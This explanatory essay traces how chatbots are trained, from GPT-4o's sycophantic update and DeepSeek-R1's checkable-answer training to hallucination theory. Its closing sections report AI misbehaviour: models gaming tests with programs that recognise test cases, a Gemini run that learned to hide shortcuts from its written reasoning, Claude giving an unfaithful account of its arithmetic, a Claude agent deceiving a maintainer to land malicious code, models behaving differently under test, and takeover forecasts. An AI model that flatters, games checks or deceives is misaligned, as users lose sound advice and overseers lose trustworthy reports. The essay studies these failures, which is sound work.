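Both conditions applied in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the chatbot praised virtually any idea users proposed and even supported outright delusions. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version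 on Monday.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin", and OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the update had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

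An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 2 on the main signal and 0 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 1 on the main signal and 2 on user feedback. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user feedback for the rest, the honest reply wins by 1.6 to 1.2. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 1.4 to 1.2.

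Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also differ from the rankings used to train InstructGPT. Paid labellers followed written instructions to compare several answers to someone else's question, while ChatGPT users see one reply to their own message and can choose whether to rate it. Users are also more easily swayed by praise for their own work, such as a business plan, than a labeller would be.

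The flattery got through OpenAI's checks for a related reason. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But the new signal rewarded the same kind of approval, so those users' response was not much of an independent check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy and released the update because the users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

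The explanation is plausible and fits the objection well, but it comes from OpenAI itself and rests on what the company called an early assessment. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the new signal, which would have shown how much of the flattery the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused.

Most of OpenAI's remedies change how it checks new versions. It promised to test for sycophancy before launch, to let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests look good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to let some users try new versions early. It also said it would adjust the training and give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Weighing long-term satisfaction should help against flattery that people tire of or come to regret, but it would do less for someone who stays happy with bad advice for months. In mathematics or programming, developers can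 often train on whether the answer is correct instead of whether anyone liked it, but most advice about a person's life can't be checked that way.

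## Which parts of the explanation still hold for the chatbots of 2026?

Developers still use all four steps that Kotenkov and Komarovsky describe: prediction, scale, instructions and human feedback. They have since added training on answers that a program can check, and tools that let a model act as well as write. Because the article stops at ChatGPT, it explains fairly well how chatbots came to hold a conversation, but not how they came to solve hard problems.

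Pre-training is still mainly next-token prediction, but the data is no longer only text. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, which documents a model from 2025, lists images, audio and video in the training data alongside web pages and code. Scale still matters, but the number of parameters is now a less reliable measure of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, almost fifty times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so each token takes about a fifth as much computation as in GPT-3.

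Google also kept instruction tuning and human preferences for Gemini 2.5, and added examples of tool use. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes a version for harder problems that Google also trained with reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving.

### Training on answers that a program can check

RLHF needs a reward model because no simple program can tell whether a letter of condolence is any good. A program can, however, compare a number with the known answer to a maths problem, or run a piece of code and see whether it works. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek used this to build a reasoning model. They first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, which skipped instruction tuning and had no human-written solutions to imitate. Starting from the pre-trained V3, they repeated five steps:

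1. The model received a question, with a request to write out its reasoning and then its answer.
2. It wrote 16 responses, which differed because of the random choice of tokens.
3. A program scored each response. For mathematics it checked the final result, and for programming it ran the code on prepared test cases. Responses also earned credit for keeping to the requested format.
4. The training program compared each score with the average of the 16.
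5. It adjusted the parameters to make above-average responses more probable and below-average ones less so, with limits on how far the model could move at once.

The comparison in step 4 gives each response an "advantage", A, calculated from its score r:

A = (r − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose all 16 responses keep to the format, so that only correctness affects their scores, and four are right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one response is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success on a hard question has a stronger effect. If all 16 are wrong, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

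Prediction remains the foundation because a model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before this kind of training can improve it. Guo and colleagues note that V3's pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which enabled the model to produce plausible attempts.

R1-Zero went through 10,400 training rounds of 32 questions each. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens as it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. Nobody had shown it how to do this, but responses that included such checks were presumably right more often, so the training made them more probable.

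R1-Zero was awkward to use, however. It mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning and was weak at writing and general questions. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, more training on checkable answers, further instruction tuning, and a last stage that included reward models. The scores, in per cent, show what the additions changed:

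| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 87.6 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 30.3 | 30.1 |

Training on instructions and preferences had much the same effect on R1 as on InstructGPT. It barely changed R1's ability at mathematics but made the model far better at doing what people asked.

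But not all the preferences came from people. To train the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had V3 compare pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek then used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because more steps with those rewards could lead the model to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

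### Longer answers and tools

A transformer does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token it writes. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and does about two arithmetic operations per parameter, or about 74 billion operations per token. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering a problem, it does about 10,000 times as much calculation as it would if it answered in a single token.

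The written steps also work as notes. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence before producing a token. Once the network has written down an intermediate result, it can retrieve that result through attention and build on it in the next token. Developers can therefore use more computation to train a larger model, as the early scaling laws describe, or to let a model write for longer when it answers.

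They can also have it answer several times. When Guo and colleagues used the most common of R1-Zero's 16 answers to each problem, its AIME score rose from 77.9% to 86.7%, well above the average for human competitors, but this took about 16 times as much computation. R1 sometimes "overthinks" simple questions, generating more reasoning than they need. It also did worse when the prompt contained solved examples, even though such examples had made GPT-3 useful.

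A model can't answer some questions by reasoning, such as Tikhomirov's example of today's weather in Moscow. A model with access to tools can write a request for the forecast in an agreed format. Ordinary software recognises the request, contacts a weather service and adds the reply to the model's context, and the model continues writing. The chatbot becomes an agent if the software repeats this loop and the model's output determines each next action.

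Тихомиров's judgement, which he shared with his students, that models were not yet ready for highly autonomous work is out of date. R1 could not use tools in January 2025, but *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a Google model controlling a four-legged robot with an arm. To learn how to throw away soda cans, the model built a simulation of a pedal bin and practised in it. Rao works for Google and chose the demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

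### "A very complex autocomplete"

In June 2025, Viktor Kudryavtsev told a seminar at Moscow State University that a language model is "not a mind but a very complex autocomplete". His slides, *Основы практического применения больших языковых моделей* ("Fundamentals of the practical use of large language models"), add that models don't reason in the human sense and only produce answers that look like the result of reasoning.

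The article's explanation of how a chatbot produces text still holds. A reasoning model with tools still calculates probabilities for the next token, picks one and repeats. But people often infer from the word "autocomplete" that the program looks no further than the next word and can only return variations on what people have already written.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested the first idea on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. Asked to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had built an approximate copy of the network from about 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began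 the second line.

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features in Claude itself at the line break. Claude ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. The same intervention at a later token had no effect. This is good evidence that Claude had chosen a rhyme in advance and wrote the line to lead up to it.

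Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their results don't show that models always plan, but one clear case is enough to refute the claim that a next-token predictor can't look ahead.

Training a model to predict the next token encourages it to plan ahead. One of the researchers gives a small example in a discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To choose "An" rather than "A", it must already have settled on a word that begins with a vowel.

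Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that human speakers also produce one word at a time. Mathematically, any process that generates whole texts can be rewritten as a series of probabilities for the next word, so producing text this way does not limit how good it can be.

"Autocomplete" also describes a reasoning model such as R1 less well than it described GPT-3. GPT-3's probabilities, like a phone keyboard's, were estimates of what a person would write next. Reinforcement learning changed R1's probabilities to favour text that led to correct answers, whether or not a person would have written it.

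The idea that models can only recombine known answers has not held since November 2026. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". No training text can have contained the proof, since nobody had found one before. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

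"It only predicts the next token" is no longer a reason to expect that a model can't do original mathematics. Alpöge took part in the work, so this was not a chatbot answering a single question unaided. The proof also doesn't settle whether Claude has a mind.

### Why chatbots still state falsehoods

Kudryavtsev's advice to always check the result holds up better today than his slogan. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

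They explain such errors by comparing two tasks: writing a true statement, and judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can serve as a judge if one counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that judges badly will also write falsehoods:

rate of false statements ≳ 2 × rate of wrong judgements

The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from small corrections". In the judging test, half of the statements are true and half are false, so a judge with no information is wrong about half the time. The formula then gives a rate of false statements close to 100%.

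Models seldom make spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns that they can learn. A birthday can't be worked out from a pattern, so if the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model has about 365 equally plausible dates to choose from. The number of birthdays that appear exactly once in the text indicates how many are missing, because when many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pre-trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

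This result holds even if the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, so the actual rate may be higher. The result assumes that the model has learned to match the probabilities in its training text. A program that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it wouldn't meet this assumption and would be useless at predicting text.

"Fact" can have a narrow meaning in the theory. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework that Kalai and colleagues extend, a fact is a statement that belongs to the kind of documents used for training. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" if it produced a true sentence that Wikipedia doesn't contain.

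Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only if the model was more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the leading tests to change their scoring, since a few extra tests for false statements can't outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

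Several things have already reduced the problem. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and related methods make models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A search tool can put the missing fact into the context, so the model can read it instead of recalling it, although the model can still misread the page or find a bad one. Reasoning helps when the model can work out the answer. V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" instead of one, probably because it processes tokens rather than letters, and a reasoning model can spell the word out first. But reasoning can't supply a birthday the model never learned. R1 solved about 80% of the AIME problems but correctly answered only 30% of SimpleQA's factual questions.

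Chatbots still sometimes get easy questions wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. This standard is stricter than it sounds, because a model that is right 99.9% of the time has only a 90% chance of being right a hundred times in a row. The risk is small for someone who asks one question, but an agent that takes hundreds of steps will often make a mistake.

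### Gaming the grade

A checking program is harder to sway with flattery than a human rater, but it can only measure what its designer thought to test. A model asked to write a working program may instead write one that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. If that program passes the check, training makes the model more likely to use the same trick again.

One possible defence is to read the model's written reasoning, where it may mention the trick. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that shows how easily this defence can fail. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had apparently made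 the model less likely to write about shortcuts, which is easier to learn than not taking them. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Written reasoning can be an unreliable record even without such a penalty. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude add 36 and 59. Inside the network, one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

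Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF at OpenAI, thinks problems of this kind could end in disaster. In Toronto on 9 November 2026, he warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals, with people no more able to stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. A week later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year at closer to 10% than 1%. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

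Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, relates the warning to training. Developers reward models for high scores, which is not the same as training them to pursue what people want, and models are learning to game the scoring. Christiano's example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent submitted malicious code to a real software project, then invented a user to help persuade the maintainer to accept it. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted, though Field says the agent also hacked the maintainer's email. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano also said models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, which makes good test results less reassuring.

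The incident is strong evidence that an agent may deceive people to complete a task, but it isn't enough to support the forecast. Christiano sees about a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI far beyond human ability will arrive within a year, and he doubts that anyone could control it. Patel summarizes Christiano's view as being that better grading will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current method has better than even odds of working on a superintelligence. These figures are an expert's judgement, and nobody can measure them.

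*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal update from Google DeepMind, gives more reason for hope. It concludes that most of the safety-related behaviour measured in Gemini seems to come from pre-training and instruction tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. If that is true of other models, developers can do a lot with well-chosen examples, and training for high scores may do less damage than Christiano fears. But the update covers only one family of models. Dragan and Popa, also at Google DeepMind, give another reason for caution. In the training run they describe, a single misplaced penalty more than tripled the share of unmentioned shortcuts.
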